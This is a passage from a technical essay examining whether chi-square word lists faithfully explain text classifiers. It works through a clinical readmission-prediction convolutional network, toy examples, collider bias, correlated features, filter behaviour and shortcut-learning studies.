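This calculation assumes that the two groups contain about the same number of words, but Liu and colleagues do not report the length of the summaries. Suppose the positive summaries were longer and held 60 percent of all the words. They would then be expected to contain 4,920 occurrences of "tablet" instead of 4,085. The gap between the observed and expected counts would shrink to 660, and the score would fall to about 221. For "postoperative" the gap would widen, because the positive summaries would be expected to contain more mentions than before, and they contain only 27. Its score would rise to about 462, putting it above "tablet". The two scores would be equal if the positive summaries held about 57 percent of the words, which would make them on average about a third longer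 than the negative ones.

| Word | Expected counts follow the number of texts | Positive texts hold 60% of all words |
|---|---|---|
| daily | 1,318 | 482 |
| mg | 1,110 | 157 |
| tablet | 1,091 | 221 |
| postoperative | 290 | 462 |
| patient | 223 | 1,094 |
| catheterization | 135 | 269 |

(The second column of scores leaves out the small contribution of all the other words in the texts.)

Liu and colleagues seem to have used neither calculation. Their table for general readmission begins with "postoperative", "daily", "tablet" and "patient". If the words are in order of their scores, the token counts cannot produce this ranking. However the words are divided between the two groups, "patient" scores higher than "tablet" whenever "postoperative" scores higher than "daily". Perhaps they applied the formula to weighted counts, such as the TF-IDF values they had prepared for the random forest.

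The direction of a word's association with readmission is more reliable than its rank. "Tablet" would stop pointing towards readmission only if the positive summaries were more than twice as long as the negative ones, and "bipap" only if they were more than ten times as long. Readers can therefore trust that the summaries of readmitted patients mention breathing support more often, but not that "postoperative" matters more than "tablet".

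### Similar lists before and after

Researchers had shown chi-square scores alongside a classifier before. Lin, Karlson and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Prediction of Rheumatoid Arthritis Disease Activity from the Electronic Medical Records*, trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to judge how active a patient's arthritis was. Its input was codes for the medical concepts in doctors' notes and a laboratory value that indicates inflammation. They first used chi-square to discard concepts unrelated to the label. They also plotted the scores of the laboratory value and the 20 highest-ranked concepts as bars, with the comment "Longer bars suggest higher impact".

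The laboratory value had the longest bar, meaning the highest chi-square score. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues also ran the classifier with different sets of features. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.748 with the laboratory value alone, 0.775 with the concepts alone and 0.831 with both. The laboratory value was therefore important to the classifier, but the concepts together were at least as important.

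Liu and colleagues cite a closer precedent when they raise the problem of interpretation. In *Scaling up data curation using deep learning* (2018), Lee, Famiglietti and colleagues trained convolutional networks to find publications that belong in two genetics databases. One is the GWAS Catalog, a collection of genome-wide association studies, which search the whole genome for variants linked to a trait. To understand the results better, Lee and colleagues counted how often each word occurred in the positive and negative publications and used a chi-square test to find the 100 most significant words for each database. For the GWAS Catalog, these included "genome", "association", "gwas" and "p" (as in "p-value"). They concluded that the publications classified as positive "contained the correct signals".

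Later in the same study, the network missed a relevant publication, giving it a score of 0.451, just below the threshold of 0.5, even though the text contained both "GWAS" and "p-value". Lee and colleagues investigated but could not find out why, because deep neural networks are, in their words, "black boxes". A list of typical words for the whole collection did not help explain this one error.

After 2019, similar methods are easier to find than direct copies of this one. In *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the posts of 1,002 Facebook users who had completed a questionnaire on suicide risk. They divided the test users into four groups, by true label and whether the prediction was correct, and used TF-IDF to find the 100 most distinctive words of each group. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they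 also examined the errors. Typical words for users correctly identified as at risk included "bad", "hurt" and "hospital", while those for users correctly classified as not at risk included "happy", "wedding" and "church".

Ophir and colleagues took the absence of "suicide", "kill" and "die" from the first group's distinctive words as a sign that the network did not rely on explicit mentions of suicide. The word counts don't establish this, because a word can be missing from such a list if it is rare or if people in the other groups use it too, and the network may still respond to it. They do call their interpretations speculative.

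Other researchers use the score only to describe texts. *Topic modeling on clinical social work notes* applies scikit-learn's chi-square function to social workers' notes to find words that distinguish ten groups of diseases. Faithfulness is not an issue there because the study had no classifier to explain.

Large language models can now predict readmission from notes without training on the task. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.876 for OpenAI's o3-mini-high on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, but clinicians rated the accuracy of the best model's written reasoning on this task at only 2.8 out of 5. *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* (Datta, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a fine-tuned language model to process the notes and combined its output with structured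 records. This approach reached an AUC of 0.85 on MIMIC-III data in which only 4 percent of the cases were 30-day readmissions.

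## How much does the list of words depend on the model?

A word's chi-square score on the correct subset depends only on the words and true labels of those texts. The network affects the scores only because the texts it got wrong are left out. The scores can look like a description of the network's predictions because the true and predicted labels are the same in this subset.

Any two models that classify the same texts correctly therefore get the same list, even if one is a convolutional network and the other a set of handwritten rules. A model that makes no errors gets the list for the whole dataset, which anyone could calculate without training a model. A very accurate model misclassifies so few texts that its list will usually be close to the list for the whole dataset.

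Separately trained networks tend to be right about the same examples. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 100 recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, to sort programming questions by language. Nearly all the networks were right about some questions, and nearly all were wrong about others. If they had made their errors independently, the share of networks that were right about a typical question would have been close to the average accuracy. For images, networks of different designs also agreed. The order in which one design learned to classify the images correctly had a correlation of 0.87 with the order for an older, much less accurate design. On another image collection, a method that does not use neural networks had a correlation of only 0.35 with a network, so the list of words from such a method might differ more.

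Given their accuracies in the readmission study, the convolutional network and the random forest must both have classified at least 319 of the same test summaries correctly. At least 60 percent of the summaries used to make the network's word list would therefore also be used to make one for the random forest. Liu and colleagues did not publish a list for the random forest, so readers can't compare the two.

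### Word lists without a classifier

Aghaebrahimian and Cieliebak (2019) used chi-square in *Towards Integration of Statistical Hypothesis Tests into Deep Neural Networks* to find the most informative words for each class in labelled training texts. One of their datasets was AG News, which has 120,000 training texts in four classes. The words for world news included "iraq", "minister" and "president", and those for sports included "season", "league" and "team". The business words included "oil", "stocks" and "prices", and the science words included "microsoft", "software" and "internet".

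Aghaebrahimian and Cieliebak then gave the lists to a neural network as additional input, so the lists existed before the classifier. The finished network classified 92.05 percent of the AG News test texts correctly. Anyone who calculated chi-square scores on those texts would presumably find much the same words and could present them as what the network had learned. The words would be just as convincing as an explanation of the two systems it was compared with, which reached 92.45 and 93.32 percent.

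The business list also contains "quickinfo", probably a remnant of the web pages that the news came from. Such a word scores high because of how the texts were collected. A network may have learned to use it as a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the task), but the word would score high even if the network ignored it.

### Two words and three models

The choice of texts does carry some information about the model. Suppose we have 100 positive and 100 negative texts, and two words, *w* and *v*, each of which occurs in 70 of the positive texts and 30 of the negative ones. Within each class the two words are independent. Of the positive texts, 49 contain both words, 21 contain only *w*, 21 contain only *v* and 9 contain neither. For the negative texts, the numbers are 9, 21, 21 and 49. On all 200 texts, both words have the score

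$$\chi^2=\frac{200\,(70\cdot 70-30\cdot 30)^2}{100^4}=32.$$

Model A predicts "positive" if a text contains *w* and "negative" otherwise. Model B does the same with *v*. Model C picks one of the two labels at random, with equal probability.

Model A is right about the 70 positive texts that contain *w* and the 70 negative texts that don't. In these 140 texts, *w* separates the classes perfectly, so it gets the highest possible score, which equals the number of texts. Model B is also right about 140 texts, but *w* occurs in 49 of the 70 positive ones and 21 of the 70 negative ones, so its score is

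$$\chi^2=\frac{140\,(49\cdot 49-21\cdot 21)^2}{70^4}=22.4.$$

The coin is right about roughly half the texts in each class, and *w* is about as common in them as before.

| | All texts | Correct for A | Correct for B | Correct for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 200 | 140 | 140 | about 100 |
| Score of *w* | 32 | 140 | 22.4 | about 16 |
| Score of *v* | 32 | 22.4 | 140 | about 16 |
| Score of *w* divided by number of texts | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 | about 0.16 |

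The list for model A correctly puts *w* first, but *v* is also on it, with a score well above the usual thresholds, even though model A ignores *v*. The list for the coin contains both words, and a reader who saw only that list could not tell that the "model" had used no words.

Comparing the scores with those from the full data resolves this. For model A, the score of *w* per text rises from 0.16 in the full data to 1 in the correct subset, while that of *v* stays at 0.16. For the coin, neither score changes, apart from random variation. The change in scores is the evidence about the model, and a list from the correct subset alone doesn't show it.

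Liu and colleagues published only the list from the summaries their model classified correctly. Flipping a coin would have classified about 354 of their 708 test summaries correctly. If words about medication and breathing support are more common in the summaries of all readmitted patients, they would probably rank near the top of a list made from those 354 summaries too. A medically sensible list is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about medicine.

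### How the selection changes a score

This kind of selection can cause what epidemiologists call collider bias, which can arise when both of the variables being studied affect who is included in the data. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, discuss data from a symptom-tracking app. Users who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely as others to report an infection. Among users who had taken a test, the association was slightly negative. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the two results come from groups of users selected in different ways.

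Whether a text belongs to the correct subset can likewise depend on both its label and its words. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, show what this does to the odds ratio, which is $AD/BC$ in the four-cell table. For *w* in the full data it is (70 · 70)/(30 · 30), or 5.44. The selection changes it only if the word and the label interact in their effect on the chance of being selected. For a single word and two classes, the result is

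$$OR_{\text{correct}}=OR_{\text{all}}\cdot\frac{r_{+,w}\;r_{-,\text{no }w}}{r_{+,\text{no }w}\;r_{-,w}}.$$

Each $r$ is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly in one cell of the table. For example, $r_{+,w}$ is the share for positive texts that contain *w*. For model B all four shares are 0.7, so they cancel out and the odds ratio stays at 5.44. For the coin they are all about 0.5, so they nearly cancel out too. For model A, the two shares in the numerator are 1 and the two in the denominator are 0, so the odds ratio becomes infinite.

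Real models fall in between. Suppose a model uses *w* along with other evidence and correctly classifies 90 percent of the positive texts with *w* and of the negative texts without it, but only 50 percent of the rest. The odds ratio then rises 3.24-fold, to 17.6. The chi-square score of *w* is about 59 on 156 texts, or 0.38 per text instead of 0.16.

The factor is above 1 if the model predicts "positive" more often for texts with *w* than for other texts with the same true label. This tendency is a property of the model, and anyone with the scores for both the full data and the correct subset can look for signs of it.

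Selecting only the texts that the model classifies correctly can also create an association that is absent from the full data. Suppose a word occurs in 50 of 100 positive texts and 50 of 100 negative texts, so its score is zero. A model that predicts "positive" when the word is present and "negative" otherwise is right half the time. Its correct subset consists of 50 positive texts with the word and 50 negative texts without it, and the word's score there is 100. A reader who took the list as a description of the texts would wrongly conclude that the word is typical of positive ones. Training is unlikely to produce a model this bad, but a better model can distort the scores in the same way to a lesser degree, so a list from the correct subset does not describe the data exactly either.

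### What the errors would add

Model A's 60 errors are the 30 positive texts without *w* and the 30 negative texts with it. In these texts *w* occurs only in the negative class, so its association with the label is reversed, and its score is 60. Model B's errors include 30 positive texts, 21 of them with *w*, and 30 negative texts, 9 of them with *w*. Here *w* scores 9.6 and is still associated with the positive class.

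The reversal happens because, with two classes, the predicted label of every error is the opposite of the true label. If *w* leads a model to predict "positive", the false positives will tend to contain *w* and the false negatives will tend not to. A researcher who discards the errors discards the texts in which the model's use of a word differs from the word's association with the true label.

Errors can also be worth studying for their own sake. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) introduces PREMISE, a method that compares the texts a model got right with those it got wrong. It looks for words and combinations of words that are more common in one group than in the other, and tries to keep the set small and free of repetition. Hedderich and colleagues applied it to a model that correctly answered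 54 percent of multiple-choice questions about photographs. The wrong answers were associated with "how many", with questions about colour and with descriptions of position.

PREMISE also found patterns in the questions the model answered correctly, such as those about who took a photo, because the answer was nearly always "photographer". A list based only on correct answers might include "who" and "photo", and a reader could easily mistake this for a sign that the model understood the picture.

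In another test, Hedderich and colleagues used a model that finds names in text. Its F1 score was 0.93 on the kind of text it was trained on but 0.61 on a broader collection. They took the 50 strongest patterns, picked five sentences containing each one and trained the model further on these. Its score rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 when they picked the sentences at random. This improvement is better evidence of the patterns' value than a plausible interpretation.

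### Scores for the predicted labels

There is a simple way to include the errors, which is to use all the texts and replace their true labels with the predicted ones. Model A predicts "positive" for the 100 texts with *w* and "negative" for the 100 without it, so *w* scores 200. Of the 100 texts that model B calls positive, 58 contain *w*, compared with 42 of the 100 others. The score is

$$\chi^2=\frac{200\,(58\cdot 58-42\cdot 42)^2}{100^4}=5.12.$$

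The score of *w* would average about 1 for the coin, as expected by chance. The score was about six times as high for model A as for model B on the correct subset, and 39 times as high with predicted labels.

Liu and colleagues could have done this in the readmission study with little extra work, by adding the false alarms to the correctly predicted readmissions and the missed readmissions to the correctly predicted non-readmissions.

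*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses the same principle. Its method looks for features that are informative about the model's output, whereas ordinary feature selection looks for features that are informative about the label in the data. It trains a second network, without needing true labels, to pick a fixed number of words from each text that together give as much information as possible about the model's probabilities. Because the method works with probabilities, it can also detect a word that changes the model's output from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing the predicted label.

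Chi-square scores for predicted labels can be high even for a word the model ignores. In the example, model B ignores *w*, yet the score is 5.12, above the 3.84 threshold, and with ten times as many texts it would be 51.2. This happens because *w* and *v* are both more common in positive texts, so texts with *w* are more likely to contain *v*. Calculating the score separately for texts with the same true label removes this effect. Among the 100 positive texts, model B predicts "positive" for 49 of the 70 with *w* and 21 of the 30 without it. Both shares are 70 percent, so the score is zero, compared with 100 for model A.

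None of this helps with a model that makes no errors, because its predicted labels match the true labels and every text in a class gets the same prediction.

### Words that occur together

A third word, *u*, occurs in exactly the same texts as *w*, but Model A does not use it. The two words have identical counts in any group of texts, so *u* also scores 140 on the correct subset and 200 with predicted labels. Calculating the scores separately for each true class doesn't distinguish the words either, because their counts also match within each class.

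Something similar probably happens in the readmission lists. In the correctly classified summaries of readmitted patients, "campus" and "parking" each occur 135 times and "garage" 121 times, perhaps because all three come from the same standard directions. The word counts would be the same whether the network used any one of these words, the whole phrase or none of it.

Attribution methods face the same difficulty if they take correlations between features into account. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict whether a person would die within five years from four features, including age and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, which is correlated with some of those features. They explained the predictions with Shapley values, which divide a result fairly among the things that contributed to it. Body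 mass index had no importance in a version that breaks the correlations between features, but it did in a version that preserves them, even though the model had never received it.

They don't consider either version wrong in general. Somebody who has been refused a loan needs to know which features the bank's model uses. In a simulation with real loan data, changing the features ranked highest by the version that breaks correlations reduced the predicted risk of default far more than changing those ranked highest by the other version. A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug cares less about any particular model and may prefer the version that preserves correlations. Chi-square scores also preserve correlations, and they treat *u* exactly like *w*.

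Correlation between words also limits what any ranking can achieve. Suppose a twin of model A uses *u* instead of *w* but makes the same prediction for every text in the collection. Chance may decide which of the two models training produces. A ranking that is faithful to the model puts *w* above *u* for model A, and *u* above *w* for its twin. A ranking that stays the same from one training run to the next can't do both, so it can only rank the two words equally. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that, in general, no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across training runs and complete, meaning that it puts every feature above or below every other.

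Caraker and colleagues found that feature rankings by SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, were unstable when they retrained the model in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the results of at least 25 trained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. Chi-square also ties *u* and *w*. This tie would be a reasonable summary of many training runs if half of them produced model A and half its twin, but it is wrong about each model.

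### When the list does describe the model

A word's rank on the correct subset is a good guide to its importance in the model if all of the following are true:

- The model responds to which words a text contains, and each word contributes on its own, regardless of its neighbours and its position.
- The model relies most on the words that are most strongly associated with the true labels, and each word affects the prediction in the direction of that association.
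- Words that the model ignores do not tend to occur together with words that it uses, beyond what their shared association with the class explains.
- The texts are independent of one another, and there are enough of them that chance has little effect on the ranking.

Assuming that the model relies most on the words most strongly associated with the labels is close to assuming what the list is supposed to show. Comparing the scores with those for the full data makes this assumption unnecessary. If the other assumptions hold, a larger change in a word's odds ratio than chance would produce indicates that the model uses the word.

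Some simple classifiers meet most of these conditions by design. One version of Naive Bayes records only whether each word is present and calculates its weight directly from its document counts in the two classes. For *w*, the difference in weight between presence and absence is the logarithm of the odds ratio, ln 5.44, or about 1.69. If *u* is also in the vocabulary, it gets the same weight, because the method treats every word as separate evidence. The chi-square scores for *w* and *u* would then both be right. The ranking could still differ from a ranking by weight, since a rare word can have a large weight and a low chi-square score. The weights also depend on the counts in all the training texts, including any the classifier gets wrong.

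A neural network has no such built-in link to the counts. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) tested how closely a network follows word statistics in its training data. They ranked words by a measure similar in purpose to chi-square, using only the training texts and their labels. They also trained a classifier based on BERT, an early transformer, and used an attribution method to find the word that contributed most to each prediction. This word was in the top 5 percent of the data-based ranking for 25.3 percent of the examples in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and for 10.8 percent in a fact-checking task.

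Du and colleagues interpret these figures as a strong preference for words at the top of the ranking. But for most examples the most important word was not near the top, and many of the top words were very common, such as function words and punctuation marks, so a word picked at random from a sentence would often be one of them too. Both tasks also depend on how two passages relate to each other, so single words should matter less than in sorting news by topic. For a network like this one, a ranking based on labels is a poor substitute for examining the predictions.

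## What can a convolutional network use that word counts miss?

A chi-square list scores every word separately. A network with filters two or three words wide also responds to combinations of words, so it can classify texts perfectly even if no single word is related to the class.

Suppose we have 100 one-sentence reviews, 25 each of "It was good", "It was not bad", "It was bad" and "It was not good". The words "good", "bad" and "not" each occur in 25 positive and 25 negative reviews, and "it" and "was" occur in all of them. The observed counts equal the expected ones, so every word scores zero.

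The toy network for "the food was not good" needs only two more filters to classify these reviews. Filter A still responds to "good" and filter B to "not good". The word "bad" gets the vector (−3, 0). Filter C is one word wide, with weights (−1, 0), and responds to "bad". Filter D is two words wide. It takes the second number in the first word's vector, subtracts the first number in the second word's vector, and adds a bias of −3, so it responds to "not bad" with 3 − (−3) − 3 = 3. The positive score is now A − B + D, and the negative score is B + C − D.

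| Review | A | B | C | D | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was good | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| It was not bad | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| It was bad | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| It was not good | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All 100 predictions are correct, so the correct subset is the whole collection, and a chi-square list would have nothing to rank. More generally, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) note in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that a variable can be useless by itself but useful together with others.

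Real reviews are less evenly balanced, and single words are often enough to classify them. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, Koupaee and Wang (2018) trained a network whose filters were all one word wide, and it correctly classified 93.2 percent of test examples from film reviews. Such a network can combine words to some extent, but it can't detect their order. The trained network correctly classified "It isn't great." as negative but misclassified "Isn't it great?", which contains the same words.

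Trained networks do learn combinations of words that are uninformative individually. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted two invented words into some of their training texts and let the order of the two words determine the label. Both words occurred in all of these texts, so neither predicted the label by itself. In this and two similar experiments, a recurrent network and BERT classified at least 99.7 percent of new texts of this kind correctly, compared with 50 percent for the same designs trained without the inserted words. But the invented words could be up to 50 words apart, and a network with a single layer of narrow filters and max pooling could not have detected their order at that distance, so its advantage over word counts is in short phrases.

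The readmission network had filters up to three words wide, so it could use short phrases as well as single words. But Liu and colleagues removed stop words without naming their list, and many standard lists include "no" and "not". If theirs did, the network received the same input for "no pneumonia" and "pneumonia".

### What the filters respond to

Jacovi and colleagues examined the filters of small networks that they had trained on reviews of films, electronics and businesses. A filter's response to an n-gram is the sum of one score per word (plus the bias, if there is one), and a word's score depends on its position in the n-gram. One filter in the electronics network gave these scores:

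| N-gram | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is extremely useful | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.50 |
| is not useful | 2.30 | −3.40 | 3.96 | 2.86 |
| am very satisfied | 2.01 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 9.26 |
| not very satisfied | −2.60 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |

The filter responds to praise, and "not" suppresses the response, which the single entry for "not" in a chi-square list can't show.

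A single filter can also respond to quite different phrases. Jacovi and colleagues took the n-grams that produced a strong response in one filter of the Yelp network and grouped them by how much each of the three words contributed to the score. In one group, with 83 percent of the n-grams, the last word contributed most, as in "was super intriguing" and "am so grateful". The other 17 percent began with phrases like "go wrong", and the first two words contributed most. "Go wrong" fits a filter for positive reviews because Yelp users mostly write that you "can't go wrong" with something. A list of single words would presumably put "wrong" on the negative side, if it included the word at all.

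Not everything that max pooling keeps is informative. Each filter passes on its largest response even if nothing in the text suits it, so some n-grams get through only because the others scored even lower. Jacovi and colleagues call these accidental, as opposed to deliberate, and looked for a threshold that separates the two:

1. They assigned each filter to the class for which the final layer gives it the most weight.
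2. They ran the network on many texts and recorded each filter's largest response and the predicted label.
3. For any threshold, they calculated its purity, which is the share of responses at or above it that occurred in texts where the network predicted the filter's class. If 80 texts reach the threshold of a positive filter and the network calls 60 of them positive, the purity is 0.75.
4. They chose the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75 and set all responses below it to zero.

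On the short film reviews, the test removed about 44 percent of the values that max pooling had kept, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99 percent of its values, so the network hardly needed it. The test is stronger evidence than a word list because it changes the network's calculation and measures the result. The removed values may still have had an effect, though, because some predictions can change while overall accuracy stays the same.

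Filter weights can mislead a reader because the word combination that scores highest may not occur in real text. Jacovi and colleagues compared the highest-scoring n-gram in real text with the highest-scoring combination of any words in the vocabulary, and the real one scored 30 percent lower on average. For one filter, the best real n-gram, "poorly designed junk", scored 7.31, while the best combination, "poorly displaying landfill", scored 10.28. If "displaying" hardly ever follows a word like "poorly", its high score in that position has little effect on predictions.

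*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports n-gram detectors in much larger networks and calls finding them in small convolutional classifiers "almost trivial" by comparison. That is fair for the basic idea, because a filter over words can only respond to n-grams. But the design alone does not imply that one filter will respond to several kinds of phrase, or that so many of the kept values are dispensable.

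### Repeated words

In the correctly classified readmission summaries, "tablet" occurs about 21 times per positive text and 10 times per negative text. A one-word filter that responds most strongly to "tablet" passes on the same number whether the word occurs once or 21 times. Wider filters may benefit indirectly, because more mentions bring more neighbouring words and so more chances of a strong response.

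Token counts, by contrast, include every mention of a word, so "tablet" could reach a score of about 1,091. With document counts, its score could not exceed 536, the number of texts. Nearly every summary contains "patient", so a one-word filter for it would respond almost identically to all of them, even though the word is in the top 20.

The number of filters also limits how much of a long text the network can use. If Liu and colleagues used 100 filters of each width, as Kim did, max pooling kept at most 300 n-grams, or 600 words in total, however long the summary was. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, expected this to lose most of the information in a long text, so they had their network classify each sentence separately and combined the results. This raised accuracy from 58.7 to 60.6 percent on medical abstracts and from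 83.4 to 85.6 percent on newsgroup posts.

Other kinds of pooling do take repetition into account. In *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Johnson and Zhang (2014) chose the settings for each task by performance on held-out data. For film and product reviews, they chose three-word filters and max pooling. For news topics, the best network had 20-word filters and averaged the responses within each of ten sections of the text, so repeating a word could raise the result. Document counts therefore match a network with max pooling more closely, while token counts may suit one that averages.

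### Words with similar vectors

Word counts treat "flavour" and "flavor" as unrelated. Suppose a collection has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and 30 of the positive ones and none of the negative ones mention the food's flavour. If all 30 use the same spelling, its chi-square score is 30.9. If ten use "flavour", ten use "flavor" and ten use a misspelling, each version scores only 10.1, and all three may drop off the list of top-scoring words.

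If the three versions have similar vectors, one filter can respond to all of them. Liu and colleagues cite this as a reason for not correcting or merging words before training. It works only for words that start with a useful vector, and a doctor's misspelling that never appears in print would not have had one. Similar vectors can also be a disadvantage, as with "good" and "bad", which had similar vectors in Kim's work before training adjusted them.

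A filter can respond to phrases that were absent from the training texts. Johnson and Zhang found strong responses to such phrases in their test reviews, including "am entirely satisfied", "is blindingly fast" and "were unacceptably bad". Their network used no pretrained word vectors, so it had presumably learned from phrases like "am very satisfied" that "am" and "satisfied" are a good sign with almost any word between them. A count of three-word phrases treats each variant as a separate feature, so it has no evidence about a variant that was absent from training.

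### Text that never reaches the network

Some words can't influence a prediction because the network never receives them. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) used networks of Kim's type, cutting longer texts to 150 words and padding shorter ones. Chi-square scores calculated from the full texts would also reflect the words after the 150th. If customers tend to put their verdict at the end of a long review, the highest-scoring words could be ones the network never received.

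Limiting the vocabulary has a similar effect. Johnson and Zhang kept the 30,000 most frequent words and replaced all others with zeros, so the network could not tell those other words apart.

Liu and colleagues do not mention cutting the discharge summaries, so this problem may not affect their lists. It is easy to avoid by counting only the words that the network received.

### Signals that the network ignores

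A network can also fail to use something that predicts the label perfectly. Hoffer, Fine and Soudry (2018), in *On the Blindspots of Convolutional Networks*, added signals of the star rating (one to five) to Yelp and Amazon reviews. In one version, the first character of each review was a code for the rating. In another, all reviews with the same rating had the same length. A third changed the characters at three fixed positions, which only partly revealed the rating.

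The network classified about 62 percent of the original reviews correctly, and none of the signals improved this significantly. A decision tree reached 100 percent with the first character, at least 99.8 percent with the length and about 69 percent with the three positions. Hoffer and colleagues did not calculate chi-square scores, but the feature "the first character is the code for five stars" matches the five-star class without exception. It would therefore get the highest possible score, both on the full data and on the reviews that the network classified correctly, so the chi-square list would rank first a feature that the network apparently ignored.

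This network read single characters and had nine layers, so the result may not carry over to Kim's design. A network may detect a whole word more easily. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added "honestly" to all five-star Yelp reviews, no one-star reviews and a rising share of those in between. After fine-tuning on these reviews, BERT classified 63.4 percent of test reviews correctly when they followed the same pattern but only 36.4 percent when the pattern was reversed, so it relied on the word. When Zhou and colleagues instead picked one of 15 phrases with similar meanings each time, such as "frankly speaking", reversing the pattern still lowered accuracy from 63.5 to 44.8 percent.

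Hoffer and colleagues suspect that the network ignores a perfect signal because a single character gets lost when the network combines information from the whole text. In a parallel experiment with images, the network learned to use a pixel that encoded the label only when the rest of the image was blank. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish between how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a model can extract it from the input, which they call availability. In experiments with artificial data, networks sometimes relied on a more available feature over one that predicted the label better. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of this bias.

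Chi-square measures how well a word predicts the label, not how available the word is to the network. However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label increased. If this also holds for words, a network is more likely to use a word with a high chi-square score, but the score does not prove that it does.

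### Scoring n-grams instead of words

The chi-square calculation works just as well for phrases. In the 100 toy reviews, "not good" occurs in 25 texts, all negative, and scores 33.3. "Not bad", "was good" and "was bad" have the same score. Scoring pairs of words therefore solves the problem that scoring single words could not.

Johnson and Zhang's error rates show roughly how much this helps on real texts. They compared their networks with a support vector machine (SVM) given either single words or n-grams. They also tested a classifier that weights each n-gram by the logarithm of how much more common it is in one class than in the other.

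| Method | Film reviews | Electronics reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, single words | 11.36% | 11.71% | 10.76% |
| SVM, up to two words | 9.74% | 9.05% | 10.59% |
| SVM, up to three words | 9.42% | 8.71% | 10.69% |
| Weighted n-grams, up to three words | 8.13% | 8.11% | 13.97% |
| Network with one layer of filters | 8.39% | 7.64% | 9.96% |

On the reviews, n-grams closed about two thirds to three quarters of the gap between the single-word SVM and the network. On film reviews, the weighted n-grams did slightly better than this network. Counts of short phrases therefore contain much of the information that a network could use for sentiment. For news topics, phrases made little difference to the SVM.

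The phrases may not appear in a top-20 list. Of the 100 n-grams with the largest weights in the SVM, 68 were single words and four had three words. Of the 100 with the largest count-based weights, seven were single words and 60 had three words. A chi-square list would probably look more like the SVM's, because a phrase can't be more common than the words in it, and rare features can't score high when the classes are of equal size.

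N-grams make the problem of similar words worse, since "not good", "not very good" and "not particularly good" all need separate entries. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, tested this on 28,386 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. A commercial filter had flagged some of the posts for censorship and identified the phrases responsible. They trained a convolutional network to predict the flags and read the n-grams that most strongly activated each of its filters. From these n-grams they could identify at least five of the most common forbidden phrases, but only three from those selected by a logistic regression, a simpler classifier that gives each n-gram its own weight. The comparison doesn't include chi-square, and the network also had the advantage of word vectors from a BERT model, which reflect a word's context.

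Scoring n-grams does nothing about ignored signals, since a phrase, like a word, can score high without the network using it.

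## Is it useful to know which words go with the label?

A chi-square list can be useful even if it describes the network badly, because it shows how the texts in the two classes differ. Anyone about to train or rely on a classifier has reason to want this information. The readmission lists are a good example, mainly because they include four words that seem unrelated to heart failure.

### Four odd words

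The word "job" occurs 252 times in the correctly classified summaries of patients who did not return and 48 times in those of patients who did. It may well come from job numbers that a transcription service added at the bottom of summaries doctors had dictated, and it probably doesn't refer to anyone's employment. The creators of MIMIC-III masked details in the notes that could identify a patient, and *Robust Privacy Amidst Innovation with Large Language Models Through a Critical Assessment* (2024) lists "Job number" among the masked categories, along with medical record numbers and serial numbers.

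The mask presumably includes the word "job", which would have remained after Liu and colleagues removed numbers from the text. If the line also had a printed label such as "job number", every dictated summary would contain the word twice. The counts would then mean that 126 of the 269 summaries for patients who did not return were dictated (47 percent), compared with 24 of the 267 for patients who did (9 percent).

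On this reading, "job" shows how the doctor produced the summary. The same may be true of some medication words. A dictated prescription might read "aspirin 81 mg q.d." ("q.d." is Latin shorthand for "every day"). Only one of those words, "mg", is among the top 20 for general readmission. A computer-generated list might also include "tablet", "sig", "PO" and "daily".

The counts only partly support this. "mg" occurs 1.9 times as often in the summaries of patients who returned, close to the ratio for "tablet" (2.1). The format alone would not produce this difference, because both versions contain "mg", so longer medication lists probably contributed too. The ratio for "daily" is 3.0, and the format may have added to that difference.

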